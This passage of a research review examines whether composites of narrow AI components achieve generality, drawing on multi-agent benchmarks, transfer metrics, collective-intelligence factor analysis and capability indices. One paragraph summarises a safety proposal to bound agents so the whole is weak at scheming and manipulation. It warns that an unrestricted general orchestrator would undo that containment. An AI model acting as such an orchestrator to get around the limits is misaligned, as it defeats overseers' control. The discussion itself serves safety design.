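| 0.1% | 0.628 in 97 steps | 0.674 in 91 steps |

With very small steps, an agent needs to know which direction is uphill, and information about the other agents' choices improves its estimate. With large steps, each additional agent it considers adds more numbers to an already complicated search, so it does better to concentrate on its own numbers. Many of the groups in the bottom row were still improving when the simulation stopped at 100 steps, so their scores are the best they had reached by then.

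The components of a composite can have too much information about one another, even when the information is correct and sending it uses no resources. This is a problem for any version of the integration view that treats more connection as always better. However, the simulation has no single-agent baseline, so it ranks ways of connecting a group without showing whether the group outperforms its members. Its agents also differ only in which other agents they can interpret, while the components of a composite can have different abilities, such as playing chess and translating.

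### A formal account with a budget

Whether a composite covers more than its components depends on how reliable it has to be and how much it may spend. *Raven* (2026), a report by the company EverMind AI on its own system for coordinating agents, includes both in its definition of capability. The capability of a system $S$, with a budget $B$ and a permitted failure rate $\delta$, is the set of tasks

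$$\mathcal{C}_S(B,\delta) = \{\, t : \Pr(S \text{ completes } t \text{ correctly at a total cost of at most } B) \ge 1-\delta \,\}$$

The composite's budget covers planning, handoffs, checks and retries as well as the work itself. Each agent that the composite has to beat receives the original request, the same budget and no help from the others. One of these agents is the orchestrator working alone, so that a composite doesn't get credit for something its orchestrator could have done without the other parts.

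*Raven* proves conditions that are sufficient for a composite to cover tasks that none of its agents covers. The agents' strengths must be complementary, their handoffs must be compatible, and errors in planning and execution must stay below a limit. For example, suppose that a task needs research and then programming, and that a system must succeed at least 80 per cent of the time. One agent does research correctly 95 per cent of the time and programming 40 per cent of the time, and the other has the opposite strengths. Either agent alone succeeds $0.95 \times 0.40 = 38$ per cent of the time. If the plan is right 98 per cent of the time and the handoff works 95 per cent of the time, and all these chances are independent, the pair succeeds about

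$$0.98 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 84 \text{ per cent}$$

of the time, so the task is in the pair's capability and in neither agent's.

A budget limit can remove a task that combining two agents had added to coverage. If the task has two steps that cost £4 each, and planning and the handoff cost £1 each, the pair needs £10 and a single agent needs £8. With a budget of £9, the pair's probability of success is zero, so neither the pair nor either agent alone covers the task. In the earlier handoff calculation, a handoff that is too expensive therefore counts the same as one that fails.

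*Raven* acknowledges that the theorem doesn't show that real agents meet these conditions, and that weaknesses in individual agents don't imply that their strengths are complementary. The system's main test of orchestration compares its plans with reference plans before any agent starts work. Raven matched the reference exactly about 10 percentage points more often than the best competitor. This is evidence about planning, and a good plan may still fail when agents hand work to one another. The agents are general language models with different harnesses, and several may share one model, in which case complementary strengths can come only from the harnesses.

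Kim and colleagues provide a little evidence on whether mixing models helps. They tested 13 mixed groups on the web-research benchmark, most of which combined a strong and a weak model from one company. Centralised mixtures scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups of the stronger model, and a mixture of strong models from Google and OpenAI scored 20 points lower. Mixtures that debated gained about 2 points. So different models don't necessarily have complementary skills, and under the formal account there is no reason to expect a gain when they don't.

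### Divisible, sequential and conflicting tasks

Judging by the finance and crafting results, groups of agents gain most on tasks that divide into parallel parts and lose most on tasks where each step depends on the last. But each conclusion rests largely on one benchmark, and nobody has yet measured divisibility in a way that predicts the outcome. Kim and colleagues give every benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1 and say that groups stop helping above about 0.40. Yet Finance Agent, at 0.407, has the largest gain in the study, and PlanCraft, at 0.419, has the largest loss. The score is also based partly on how badly groups did on each benchmark, so it partly describes the results it is supposed to predict.

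Conflicting aims also seem to worsen performance. In *AgentWorld* (2026), a benchmark for groups of language-model agents, the main models tested completed 50 to 100 per cent of survival tasks, 8 to 46 per cent of trading tasks, and 0 to 50 per cent of tasks that needed close coordination. Even with the best model, fewer than a third of the agents' actions contributed to success. The trading results fit the finding by Meluso and colleagues about negotiation, although trading tasks may be difficult for reasons other than conflict.

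The prediction about sequential tasks probably reverses for narrow components. Crafting groups did worse than an agent that could do the whole job, because dividing the work added overhead and no new skills. Neither a translator nor a chess program can handle the Russian chess manual alone, so they gain from working in sequence. Sequential tasks should therefore favour a composite when each step needs a skill that only one component has and the handoffs work, but count against it when one component could do every step. Composites of narrow components may gain less from divisible tasks than the finance results suggest, because a component helps only if it has the skill for its share of the work.

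Composites of narrow programs exist, but the available ones don't test this prediction well. The portfolios of logic solvers gained a great deal from routing, but their solvers all do one kind of job and never divide a problem between them. IBM's Watson, which beat two human champions at the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, is closer to a real test. Its DeepQA software combined many programs, some of which proposed answers while others each scored one kind of evidence, such as whether the dates fitted. A program that only checks dates can't answer any question alone. If all the parts are like that, their standalone scores add up to zero and a single right answer makes the composite superadditive, so the label isn't very informative. Measuring how the composite performs with one program removed at a time would be more informative, but it can understate the value of programs that overlap, as it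 did for the two near-identical logic solvers.

What is missing is an experiment that joins narrow programs with different skills, gives every arrangement the same budget, and includes a general model as a control. It could compare these systems on divisible, sequential and conflicting tasks:

| System | What its score would show |
|---|---|
| Each narrow program alone | The coverage of the collection |
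| The programs with a simple router | How much coverage the routing loses |
| The same, with handoffs in a fixed format | What joining the parts adds |
| The same, with a language model as orchestrator | What a general component adds |
| The language model alone | How much of the result needs the narrow programs |

The last row matters most for generality. Suppose the programs cover 70 of 100 tasks, and the composite with a language model as orchestrator solves 90. If the language model alone solves 88, the narrow programs have added almost nothing. If it alone solves 50, the composite solves 20 more tasks than the programs and 40 more than the model. The model alone may still be able to solve some of the tasks that the programs can't, so the testers would also have to count the tasks that the composite solved but neither the model nor any program solved alone. That count would be the most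 direct evidence of superadditivity, and none of the studies above reports it for narrow parts.

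## Whether what one part learns helps the others

The experiments on groups of agents show what trained parts can do together, but not whether what one part learns helps the others. A collection of separate systems looks weakest on this second measure, called transfer. Separate chess and draughts programs, for example, gain nothing from each other's practice. Researchers in continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another, have standard formulas for measuring transfer.

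### Forward and backward transfer

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, train a model on $T$ tasks in turn and test it on all of them after each one. $R_{i,j}$ is its score on task $j$ just after it has learned task $i$, and $b_j$ is its score on task $j$ before any training. Then:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\bigl(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\bigr) \qquad\qquad \text{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\bigl(R_{i-1,i}-b_i\bigr)$$

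Backward transfer (BWT) is the average change in a model's score on earlier tasks from when it learned each one to the end of training. Forward transfer (FWT) is the average head start the model has on a task just before learning it.

Suppose one shared network learns chess, then draughts, then translation, while a composite learns the same tasks with a separate component for each. The table gives invented test scores out of 100.

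| Stage | Shared: chess | Shared: draughts | Shared: translation | Separate: chess | Separate: draughts | Separate: translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After chess | 80 | 30 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| After draughts | 70 | 85 | 10 | 80 | 80 | 10 |
| After translation | 60 | 75 | 85 | 80 | 80 | 85 |

The shared network's forward transfer is $\frac{(30-10)+(10-10)}{2} = 10$, because learning chess gave it a head start in draughts. Its backward transfer is $\frac{(60-80)+(75-85)}{2} = -15$, because learning new tasks lowered its scores on earlier ones. Continual-learning researchers call severe losses of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

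The separate components score zero on both measures, however many tasks there are. A component changes only when its own task comes up, so $R_{T,i}$ always equals $R_{i,i}$, and $R_{i-1,i}$ always equals $b_i$. The components can therefore neither help nor harm one another. This isn't necessarily a disadvantage, since the composite finishes with an average of about 82 and the shared network with about 73.

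The zeros are for a router that never makes mistakes. If a trained router starts sending one chess question in ten to the new translator, which gets them all wrong, the chess score falls from 80 to 72 and backward transfer becomes −4.

This version of forward transfer uses only the score before draughts training began, so it leaves out the shared network's higher score after training, 85 against the separate program's 80. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) instead compares the score just after learning each task with that of an independent model trained on that task alone. On this measure, the shared network gets $\frac{(85-80)+(85-85)}{2} = 2.5$. Separate components always get zero because they are the independent models.

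Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compared separate networks with a single shared one on 20 tasks, each of which was to recognise handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. After one pass through the data, a separate small network for each angle averaged 56 per cent accuracy, with no change on earlier tasks. A single network that learned the angles in turn averaged 53 per cent and lost 8 points on earlier tasks. Their method, which stores some old examples and adjusts any update that would make the network worse on them, reached 86 per cent and gained 5 points on earlier tasks.

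The 30-point gap between that method and the separate networks shows how much related tasks can gain from sharing, but part of the gap comes from size, since each separate network had a twentieth as many hidden units. The separate networks also may not have been entirely separate, because the search for the best settings included the option of starting each new network as a copy of the last one.

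### Networks with reusable parts

Some networks fall between these two extremes. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (2026) compares a modular network with a single network as each learns one task, then a second, then the first again. The modular network showed little transfer and little interference, however similar the tasks were. The single network showed much more interference, especially when the two tasks were similar but not the same. These results are close to the pattern in the invented table.

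Learning transfers better between tasks that can reuse the same parts. In *Separating the what and how of compositional computation* (2025), a network infers which of its shared computations the current task needs. Learning one task sped up learning another for nearly every pair of tasks. The main exceptions were two memory tasks, which benefited reliably only from other memory tasks. When training on the first task stopped early, the network kept improving at it while learning the second (positive backward transfer).

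*Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (Zhou, Watson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether simulated robot arms reuse what they have learned. Each sequence ends with a task that recombines the earlier ones. For example, the robot learns to move a cube, then to open a drawer, and finally to open the drawer and put the cube inside. In most other tests, new tasks mix familiar and new content, so a good score might come from learning quickly rather than from reuse.

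One modular system predicts the effects of actions with several small networks, called experts, and a router that blends their outputs. For each new task, the system adds three experts and freezes the old ones. Freezing protects the old experts from damage, and the router can still use them to help with the new task. The system balanced reuse against forgetting better than the usual methods for training a single network, but no system fully solved the problem.

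Transfer can happen between the narrow parts of this system, but they have more in common than a chess program and a translator do. All the experts take their input from one encoder, which turns camera images into numbers, so they share a representation from the start. The encoder also keeps learning, so the meaning of a frozen expert's input may gradually change. To remove this effect, Zhou and colleagues also tried an encoder that they trained in advance and then froze. They trained it on demonstrations of all the tasks, including the final ones, so that version had some preparation that a system facing unforeseen tasks wouldn't get.

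### Storing lessons or changing weights

A learner can also keep what it learns outside its network, as notes or programs. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) puts this on the same scale as changing the network's weights. Its test is a stream of 200 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles of 25 types. Each type comes up eight times, with a new input every time and up to 140 other puzzles in between. The learner has a budget of 16 units per puzzle. It can use one unit to see a worked example, and each wrong answer also uses one. Failing a puzzle uses all 16.

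After the stream, the evaluators freeze the learner and give it two tests of 100 puzzles each. One has new puzzles of the 25 types it has seen, and the other has types it has never seen. They compare the resources it uses with what the same learner uses when they wipe its memory before every puzzle. If the learner uses 6 units per puzzle with its memory intact and 8 when wiped, the reduction is 0.25, or a quarter of the wiped learner's use. A reduction on unseen types is the transfer that matters most for generality.

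The main comparison used two language models, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. In the table, the harness is prime-agent, which is off-the-shelf, and "guidance" means instructions for the model to write a program for each type, check it, save it and reuse it.

| What the learner keeps | Qwen, seen types | Qwen, unseen types | GLM, seen types | GLM, unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
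| Worked examples it has paid for | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| One tested program per type | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Its own notes in the harness | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| The same, with guidance | 0.03 | About 0 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Changes to its weights | 0.57 | 0.29 | – | – |

The second row is the closest the experiment comes to a composite of narrow parts. The learner ends up with a library of small programs, each good for one type of puzzle, and the label on each puzzle shows which program to use. The library works well on the types it covers but gives no measurable savings on the others. The language model that wrote the programs is the builder here, and it was no better at a new type of puzzle after the stream than before.

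On seen types, the harness notes often failed because the harness didn't show GLM the right rule. GLM saved a rule for every type, but the harness showed it only six entries per session and chose them before the type was known. As a result, GLM saw the right rule on only 40 of 154 returns. The system failed to pass information to itself, as also happened between turns in ARC-AGI-3.

Lenton and colleagues report that no harness method generalised measurably to unseen types in the main comparison. Longer testing, with three runs and many extra plays of the test, showed one small exception, in which GLM's own notes saved 0.08 on unseen types (95 per cent interval 0.03 to 0.12).

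Some transfer should have been possible, because the puzzles have a lot in common. The generators for all 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles use one library of 160 basic functions, such as filling cells or shifting objects, and an earlier system solved 59 of the 400 evaluation puzzles with programs written in that library. A learner that stored the basic functions could have reused some of them on a new type of puzzle. These learners instead stored whole programs, rules for one type, or general advice, and Lenton and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to this. The result is therefore evidence against storing finished solutions, but much weaker evidence against storing reusable pieces.

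What Qwen learned through changes to its weights did transfer to new puzzles. Between puzzles, GLM read guidance that Qwen did not see and replied to the situations Qwen had met, and Qwen trained on those replies. Qwen solved 13 to 26 of the 100 unseen puzzles before training and 47 to 52 after. Part of the improvement came from learning to use the harness, since untrained Qwen did worse with it than in a simple question-and-answer loop. But giving untrained Qwen the guidance raised its score to only 22 to 33, so the trained model probably learned something about the puzzles too.

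The comparison favours weights in one respect, because Qwen had a stronger model to imitate. A fairer comparison is with the version in which GLM wrote notes for Qwen. Even when both had the guidance, these notes saved 0.34 on seen types and nothing measurable on unseen ones. Attempts to train Qwen's weights without a teacher failed, though, so changing the weights isn't enough by itself. The intervals also don't account for differences between training runs, and all the learners are general language models. The experiment shows what shared weights can do for one learner, but separate components have no equivalent.

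### Learning a narrow skill from broad data

If learning one skill can help with another, a component trained only on its own task may miss that help. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) shows an extreme case of this with artificial tasks. A network sees a string of ones and zeros and has to say whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Four simple tasks each use their own four positions, and one combined task uses all 16.

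When the training data contained all five tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined task within two billion samples, usually in fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 learned it within two billion when trained on the combined task alone, even though they apparently saw far more examples of it. This is probably because a network trained on all five tasks first finds the four small answers and then only has to combine them, which is much easier than finding a pattern over 16 positions at once.

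So a narrow skill may need practice in the skills it depends on, but it doesn't necessarily need a general system, since five related tasks were enough here. A builder who knew how the combined task breaks down could even train four narrow components and a fifth that takes their answers as input. Handoffs would then make the fifth skill easier to learn as well as possible to perform. But for most useful skills, nobody has a complete list of the prerequisites, and broad training data may be the simplest way to include them.

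Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is elsewhere. They point out that developers can train self-driving cars without a broad collection of text. The chess programs and logic solvers in the earlier examples are also evidence that good narrow parts don't always need broad training.

The other way to get a narrow part is to cut one out of a general network. This is hard because skills tend to share neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated groups of odd-or-even tasks, then tried to keep only one group by removing the neurons that mattered least to it. Performance on that group often fell quickly. A little retraining restored it, but retraining could often restore some of the unwanted skill too. The overlap between the two groups varied a lot from one network to another. Extra training with a penalty that pushes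 whole neurons towards zero separated the skills much better, and the unwanted one then didn't come back.

Pruning a general network was still a more efficient way to make a narrow one than training a small network from scratch or training one to imitate a larger network. This held for both recognising even digits and predicting Python code. For Python code, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant, which suggests that no particular set of neurons handled Python. The digit and code models were tested only on their narrow tasks, so they may have kept other skills.

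That comparison leaves out the cost of training the general network. If the best narrow parts come from cutting up a general model, a composite made of them owes its abilities to that model, as the builder view would predict. Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether the apparent generality of today's models comes from a large collection of task-specific circuits or from one unified algorithm. If it comes from separate circuits, it should be possible to move them into strong specialists. If it comes from one algorithm, narrow systems as strong as general ones may be hard to make.

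### Agents that specialise

Training a general agent for one job often makes it worse at others. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model by trial and error in one text environment and tested it in three more. The four environments were ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (online shopping), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory). The table shows success rates in per cent for a version of the model that had some preparation in every environment except Sokoban.

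| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

The agent's 12 scores in environments it had not just trained on were all below the starting model's. Without the preparation, training on ALFWorld or WebShop slightly improved the Sokoban score, but the other scores also fell. Liu and colleagues found smaller losses after training in environments with more information to read and longer plans to make. Adding irrelevant text to what the agent saw during training also helped, but only one of the nine scores with added text for this version of the model was above the starting model's.

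A composite could avoid these losses by keeping all four specialists. With a perfect router, it would average 59.4 per cent across the four environments, compared with 23.1 per cent for the starting model. But in a fifth environment, judging from the table, the starting model would probably do better than any of the specialists. The composite should therefore also keep the starting model, which would be its most general part.

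New components can also cause trouble for existing ones by changing the tools available to them. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to near-perfect scores on simple map and calculation tasks, then renamed tools, altered what a tool did while keeping its name, returned errors, or set tasks that needed the same kind of reasoning in a new domain. Agents trained on worked examples and agents trained by trial and error both got worse. The first group relied too much on memorised names, and the second was poor at recognising when a task was impossible. Each agent was a general language model, so a narrow component with a fixed input format would presumably cope even less well.

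### Sharing data, tools and notes

A defender of composites could reply that separate parts can share what they learn through common data, tools or written notes.

*Continual-ARC* offers some evidence that pooling data helps. When Qwen's weights learned from two users who each brought 25 puzzle types, the saving on unseen types rose from 0.29 to 0.40, then levelled off at 0.39 with four users. But the pooled data trained a single set of weights, so this result doesn't show that one component's learning helps another. If a draughts program and a chess program each train on the pooled data, the draughts program may well improve from seeing chess games, but that improvement comes from its own training and not from anything the chess program learned. For the chess program's learning to help, it would have to add something new to the pool, such as a game it had analysed and labelled.

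Shared tools can produce transfer that the formulas detect. Suppose the chess and draughts programs call the same search routine, and work on draughts improves it. If this raises the chess score from 80 to 86, backward transfer in the three-task example is $\frac{(86-80)+0}{2} = 3$. On the builder view, the composite gets credit for this only if the draughts program, not an engineer, improved the routine. Because the programs share the routine, they are no longer fully separate, and a change that helps draughts could also make chess worse.

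The best direct evidence that what one part learns can help others comes from notes. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, gave coding agents three notes from a pool produced during other kinds of coding work. On six benchmarks, the average success rate of agents based on GPT-5-mini rose from 52.3 to 56.0 per cent. General insights worked best. Full records of earlier work raised the average by only 1.1 points and lowered the success rate on two benchmarks, because their details could distract the agent. Most of what transferred was working practice, such as checking a program's interfaces before editing it and testing it afterwards. Notes could also help a model other than the one that produced them.

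This seems to conflict with *Continual-ARC*, where notes barely helped with unseen puzzles. But the coding benchmarks share programming languages and command-line tools, so a habit from one is useful unchanged in another. The puzzles share smaller pieces, which a solver has to extract and recombine. The gains in coding are also modest. The 8.3-point gain on one benchmark is probably a single extra task, since its scores change in steps of one twelfth.

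Most importantly, each agent that read the notes was a general language model. A chess program that accepts only positions can't use advice to test code before submitting it. An orchestrator that could translate the advice into a change in the chess program would have to understand both, and the orchestrator would then be doing the transfer.

### A test for a composite

The clearest test of transfer between parts would be to compare two copies of the same composite. In one copy, the chess component trains on 10,000 new games, while the other copy is left unchanged. The draughts component in each copy then learns a version of draughts that neither the system nor its builders have seen. If it needs 60 games to reach a set standard in the copy with the extra chess training and 100 in the other, chess practice has cut the number of games needed by 40%.

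The testers should then erase anything the components share, such as a library of routines or a store of notes, and repeat the comparison. If the benefit disappears, it came through the shared material. They should also run the test without any general language model in the composite, because such a model could by itself pass on what one component learned. They would need several training runs to distinguish a benefit from ordinary variation.

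The same experiment should retest chess after the draughts training. Once parts share anything that learning can change, learning a new game may affect how well the system plays earlier ones (backward transfer), so a composite that learns new games faster might be getting worse at the old ones.

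## Whether one number can express a composite's generality

A composite may learn new games faster while getting worse at its old ones, so describing its performance takes at least two results, plus others for coverage, handoffs and running costs. Buyers and regulators would usually prefer a single figure. A single figure is a fair summary if the measures it combines tend to rise and fall together, as people's scores on different mental tests do. Psychologists have looked for the same pattern in groups of people, which are also composites, though their members are already general.

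### A general factor in human groups

Factor analysis finds a weighted total of test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between test takers. In intelligence tests, the main factor, which psychologists call *g*, generally accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variance in scores.

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, applied the method to 699 people working in groups of two to five. In their first study, 40 groups of three worked on visual puzzles, brainstorming, joint moral judgements and other tasks. One factor, which they called *c*, for collective intelligence, accounted for 43 per cent of the variance, and the next accounted for 18 per cent. In a second study of 152 groups, the two figures were 44 and 20 per cent.

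In the first study, a group's *c* score also correlated at 0.52 with its results at draughts against a computer, a task not used to calculate *c*. Across both studies, the members' average intelligence correlated with *c* at only 0.15. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had lower *c* scores.

The 43 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. If $k$ tasks have an average correlation of $r$ with one another, the first factor's share is roughly

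$$\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}$$

so five completely unrelated tasks would still give 20 per cent. The average correlation in the first study was 0.28, which gives about 42 per cent. The share also varies a lot by task. Squaring each task's correlation with *c* shows that the factor accounts for 74 per cent of the variance in matrix puzzles but only 14 per cent in brainstorming.

Crede and Howardson (2017) made a similar objection in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, after re-examining six published samples totalling 487 groups. They found that the general factor explained little of the variance on many tasks. They also suspected that two artefacts had inflated the correlations. Some groups seemed to have made little effort, which would lower their scores on every task, and the data were nested, so the results were not all independent. Woolley and two colleagues published a reply in 2018.

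The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), supports the factor. It combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and found that *c* predicted performance on a range of tasks outside the original tests. The way a group worked together was the best predictor of *c*. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where two of the researchers worked, it mattered about twice as much as members' individual skill.

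Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) were more doubtful in *g versus c*. Across eight samples with 857 groups, they found a correlation of 0.26 between *c* and outside tasks (95 per cent interval 0.10 to 0.40), so *c* explained about 7 per cent of the variance in those tasks. In the five samples that allowed a comparison, the correlation for members' average IQ was weaker, at 0.06. But earlier meta-analyses of group performance had found a correlation of 0.28 for average IQ, about the same as for *c*. Rowe and colleagues also report that every attempt to reproduce the factor involving Woolley or her co-authors had succeeded, and that all other attempts had failed at least in part.

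Researchers who accept the *c* factor have since divided it into parts. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) analysed 22 studies with the same total numbers of people and groups. A hierarchical model with three factors, for collective memory, attention and reasoning, fitted the data better than the other plausible models. Two groups with the same *c* score could therefore have different strengths.

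### Thomson's dice

Even if later studies confirm *c* and somebody finds a similar factor in the scores of many composites, it wouldn't follow that some composites have more general ability than others, for reasons the psychologist Godfrey Thomson explained.

Charles Spearman, who discovered the pattern behind *g*, had argued that a certain regularity in the correlations between tests proved that one general factor ran through all of them. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, imitated ten tests with dice. A pupil's score on a test was the total of a particular set of dice, and two tests had correlated scores if their sets shared some dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards one test each. The other 36 counted towards several tests, but never more than five of the ten. For example, one test used 20 dice and another used 21, with 5 in common, which gives an expected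 correlation of

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{20 \times 21}} \approx 0.24$$

Thomson and his students threw all the dice 36 times, once for each pupil in an imaginary class. The scores passed Spearman's test for a general factor, although Thomson had built them without one. He estimated that it would take more than a thousand pupils to distinguish these scores from ones that did contain a general factor.

In his later work, Thomson supposed that each test draws at random on a large pool of small, independent abilities. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sets out the mathematics. If one test uses a fraction $p$ of the $N$ abilities and another uses a fraction $q$, they can expect to share $pqN$ of them, so their expected correlation is

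$$\frac{pqN}{\sqrt{pN \times qN}} = \sqrt{pq}$$

If each test uses half of the abilities, the correlation is 0.5. If one uses 80 per cent and the other 20 per cent, it is 0.4.

The same arithmetic applies to composites. Suppose a thousand companies each build a composite from the same 100 kinds of component, and the quality of each component varies independently from one company to the next. Each of five tests uses a random half of the components and adds up their results. Any two tests will have a correlation of about 0.5, so the first factor will account for about 60 per cent of the variance, more than Woolley and colleagues found in groups of people. The factor appears only because the tests share components. No component helps any other, and a company with a good chess program is no more likely than the others to have a good translator.

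Thomson claimed only that Spearman's calculations could not settle whether general ability exists. Tredoux goes further in Spearman's defence. He argues that abilities that can contribute to any test are just general ability cut into small pieces, and that Thomson's model leaves out whatever organises the work on a problem whose steps depend on one another. This is a reasonable objection to Thomson's account of the mind, but it is weaker for composites, because an engineer can see that the chess program contributes nothing to a translation. The exception is a composite that relies on the same language model for all five tests. That model would be a general part, and the factor would reflect it.

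Factor analysis can't distinguish these two cases, but testers can by running each component alone. Psychologists can't do this with people. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that the correlations in Thomson's model would disappear if each test measured a single attribute, but that such tests seem impossible to make for people.

### What a factor describes

A factor describes how systems in a population differ from one another. It needn't describe anything inside one of them. Suppose that three companies sell a chess program and a translator in one package, and that the companies with more money buy better versions of both:

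| Company | Chess | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 50 |
| Medium | 70 | 70 |
| Large | 90 | 90 |

One factor accounts for all the variance here. It is a measure of the companies' budgets and not of anything the two programs share.

Conversely, a thousand identical copies of a very capable system would show no factor, because they don't differ, even though each copy might be able to learn almost anything.

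Researchers on human intelligence have a related dispute. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* contrasts two readings of *g*, as a cause of people's performance on cognitive tests or as a consequence of it. The second reading is clearly right for the three packages, since the factor only summarizes what the companies bought. To show that a composite has a general capacity, testers would have to change one part of it and see whether its results elsewhere change, as in the experiment with the draughts component.

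### An early attempt with machines

Michel Halmes's 2013 master's thesis, *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, was an early attempt to measure the intelligence of a group of machines directly. Halmes simulated groups of agents and asked whether a group could be significantly more intelligent than its best member, and whether working together could make it less intelligent. He represented each agent's ability with an item response function, which gives the probability that an agent of a given ability will solve a problem of a given difficulty.

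Groups in the simulations could combine their answers by voting. Halmes also had them divide several problems among their members using a model from swarm research, in which an agent takes on a problem when the signal that it needs attention reaches that agent's threshold. Some groups contained specialists, and he varied whether groups had information about the problems' difficulty and their members' ability. He considered the ability to choose suitable problems and specialise important to a group's intelligence, along with adding members and making decisions jointly.

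When the parts of a composite are narrow, allocating problems among them matters more than voting. If three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, independently, a majority vote is right 78 per cent of the time. But if one agent is a specialist who is right 90 per cent of the time and the other two are guessing, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, 20 points worse than the specialist alone. A single score for the group would therefore depend heavily on how the group assigns problems.

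Halmes's thesis simulated abstract agents whose abilities were just numbers, so its list of what to vary is useful, but it is not evidence about real composites.

### Indices that pool many benchmarks

Item response functions are also the basis of some current rankings of AI models. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes, pools the results of many benchmarks to estimate one ability for each model. The basic formula for the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

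$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ determines how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The index fits all these quantities to the published scores together, so two models can be compared even if they took different benchmarks, provided that other models' results link them.

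The formula assumes that a system that does well on hard benchmarks will do at least as well on easy ones. This is roughly true of general language models but often false of collections of specialists. In the following invented example, the benchmark difficulties are 0, 2 and 4, and $\alpha_b$ is 1 for every benchmark. The fit chooses the ability at which the expected scores add up to the same total as the actual scores.

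| System | Easy benchmark | Medium benchmark | Hard benchmark | Fitted ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 88% | 50% | 12% | 2 |
| Composite of specialists | 12% | 50% | 88% | 2 |

The two systems get the same ability, but that number predicts only the general model's scores. The error for the composite grows if its owners report only the hard benchmark, for which it has a strong component. The fitted ability is then 6, which implies a score above 99 per cent on the easy benchmark, where the composite scores 12 per cent.

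To be placed on such an index, composites would therefore have to attempt every benchmark in the pool, with the router choosing the component each time. The difficulties would also have to be estimated again, because an estimate from one kind of system doesn't carry over to another. Chess positions that are hard for a language model, for example, may be easy for a chess program. The publishers would then have to report how far each system's actual scores are from the ones its estimated ability predicts. If the gaps are as wide as those in the table, the single number doesn't summarise the composite's abilities.

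### A capability profile

The alternative is a capability profile, which reports several figures separately. Some evaluators of language-model agents have already moved toward this approach. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Lassiter and Bent describe, runs agents on nine benchmarks with one harness and ranks them on several dimensions. Its developers complained that existing evaluations ignored differences in cost.

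*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, proposes designing a system's capability profile by building it from agents whose abilities are deliberately limited. The whole can then be strong at reasoning and coding but weak at scheming and manipulation. A single score that counted every ability would be lower because of these intended weaknesses. The paper also warns that a fully general orchestrator with unrestricted access would undo the design by recreating a single powerful system at a higher level.

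For measuring generality, a profile of a composite needs at least four entries:

- **Coverage:** measured by running each component separately.
- **Tasks that cross parts:** the share of tasks needing more than one component that the composite solves.
- **Cost:** the price of a run, including any failed attempts.
- **Cost of a new task:** the examples, money and engineers' time needed to reach a set standard on an unseen task.

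The example of 100 tasks, 80 needing one skill and 20 needing two, shows what the entries add. The linked composite has the original three components, handoffs that work about 62 per cent of the time, and a builder that makes new components. The broad composite has an extra component for the ten missing single-skill tasks but no handoffs, and relies on outside engineers for anything new. Suppose that each attempt costs £1 for a single-skill task and £3 for a two-skill task, and that neither composite attempts tasks it has no means of doing.

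| Entry | Linked composite | Broad composite |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 70 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Two-skill tasks solved | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Total score | 80 | 80 |
| Cost of the test | £130 | £80 |
| Examples needed per new single-skill task | 100 | 1,000 |

Both score 80, but only because exactly a fifth of the tasks need two skills. The linked composite solves 87.5 per cent of single-skill tasks and half of the two-skill ones, while the broad composite solves all of the single-skill tasks and none of the others. Changing the mixture changes the ranking:

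| Share of tasks that need two skills | Linked composite | Broad composite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 100% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |
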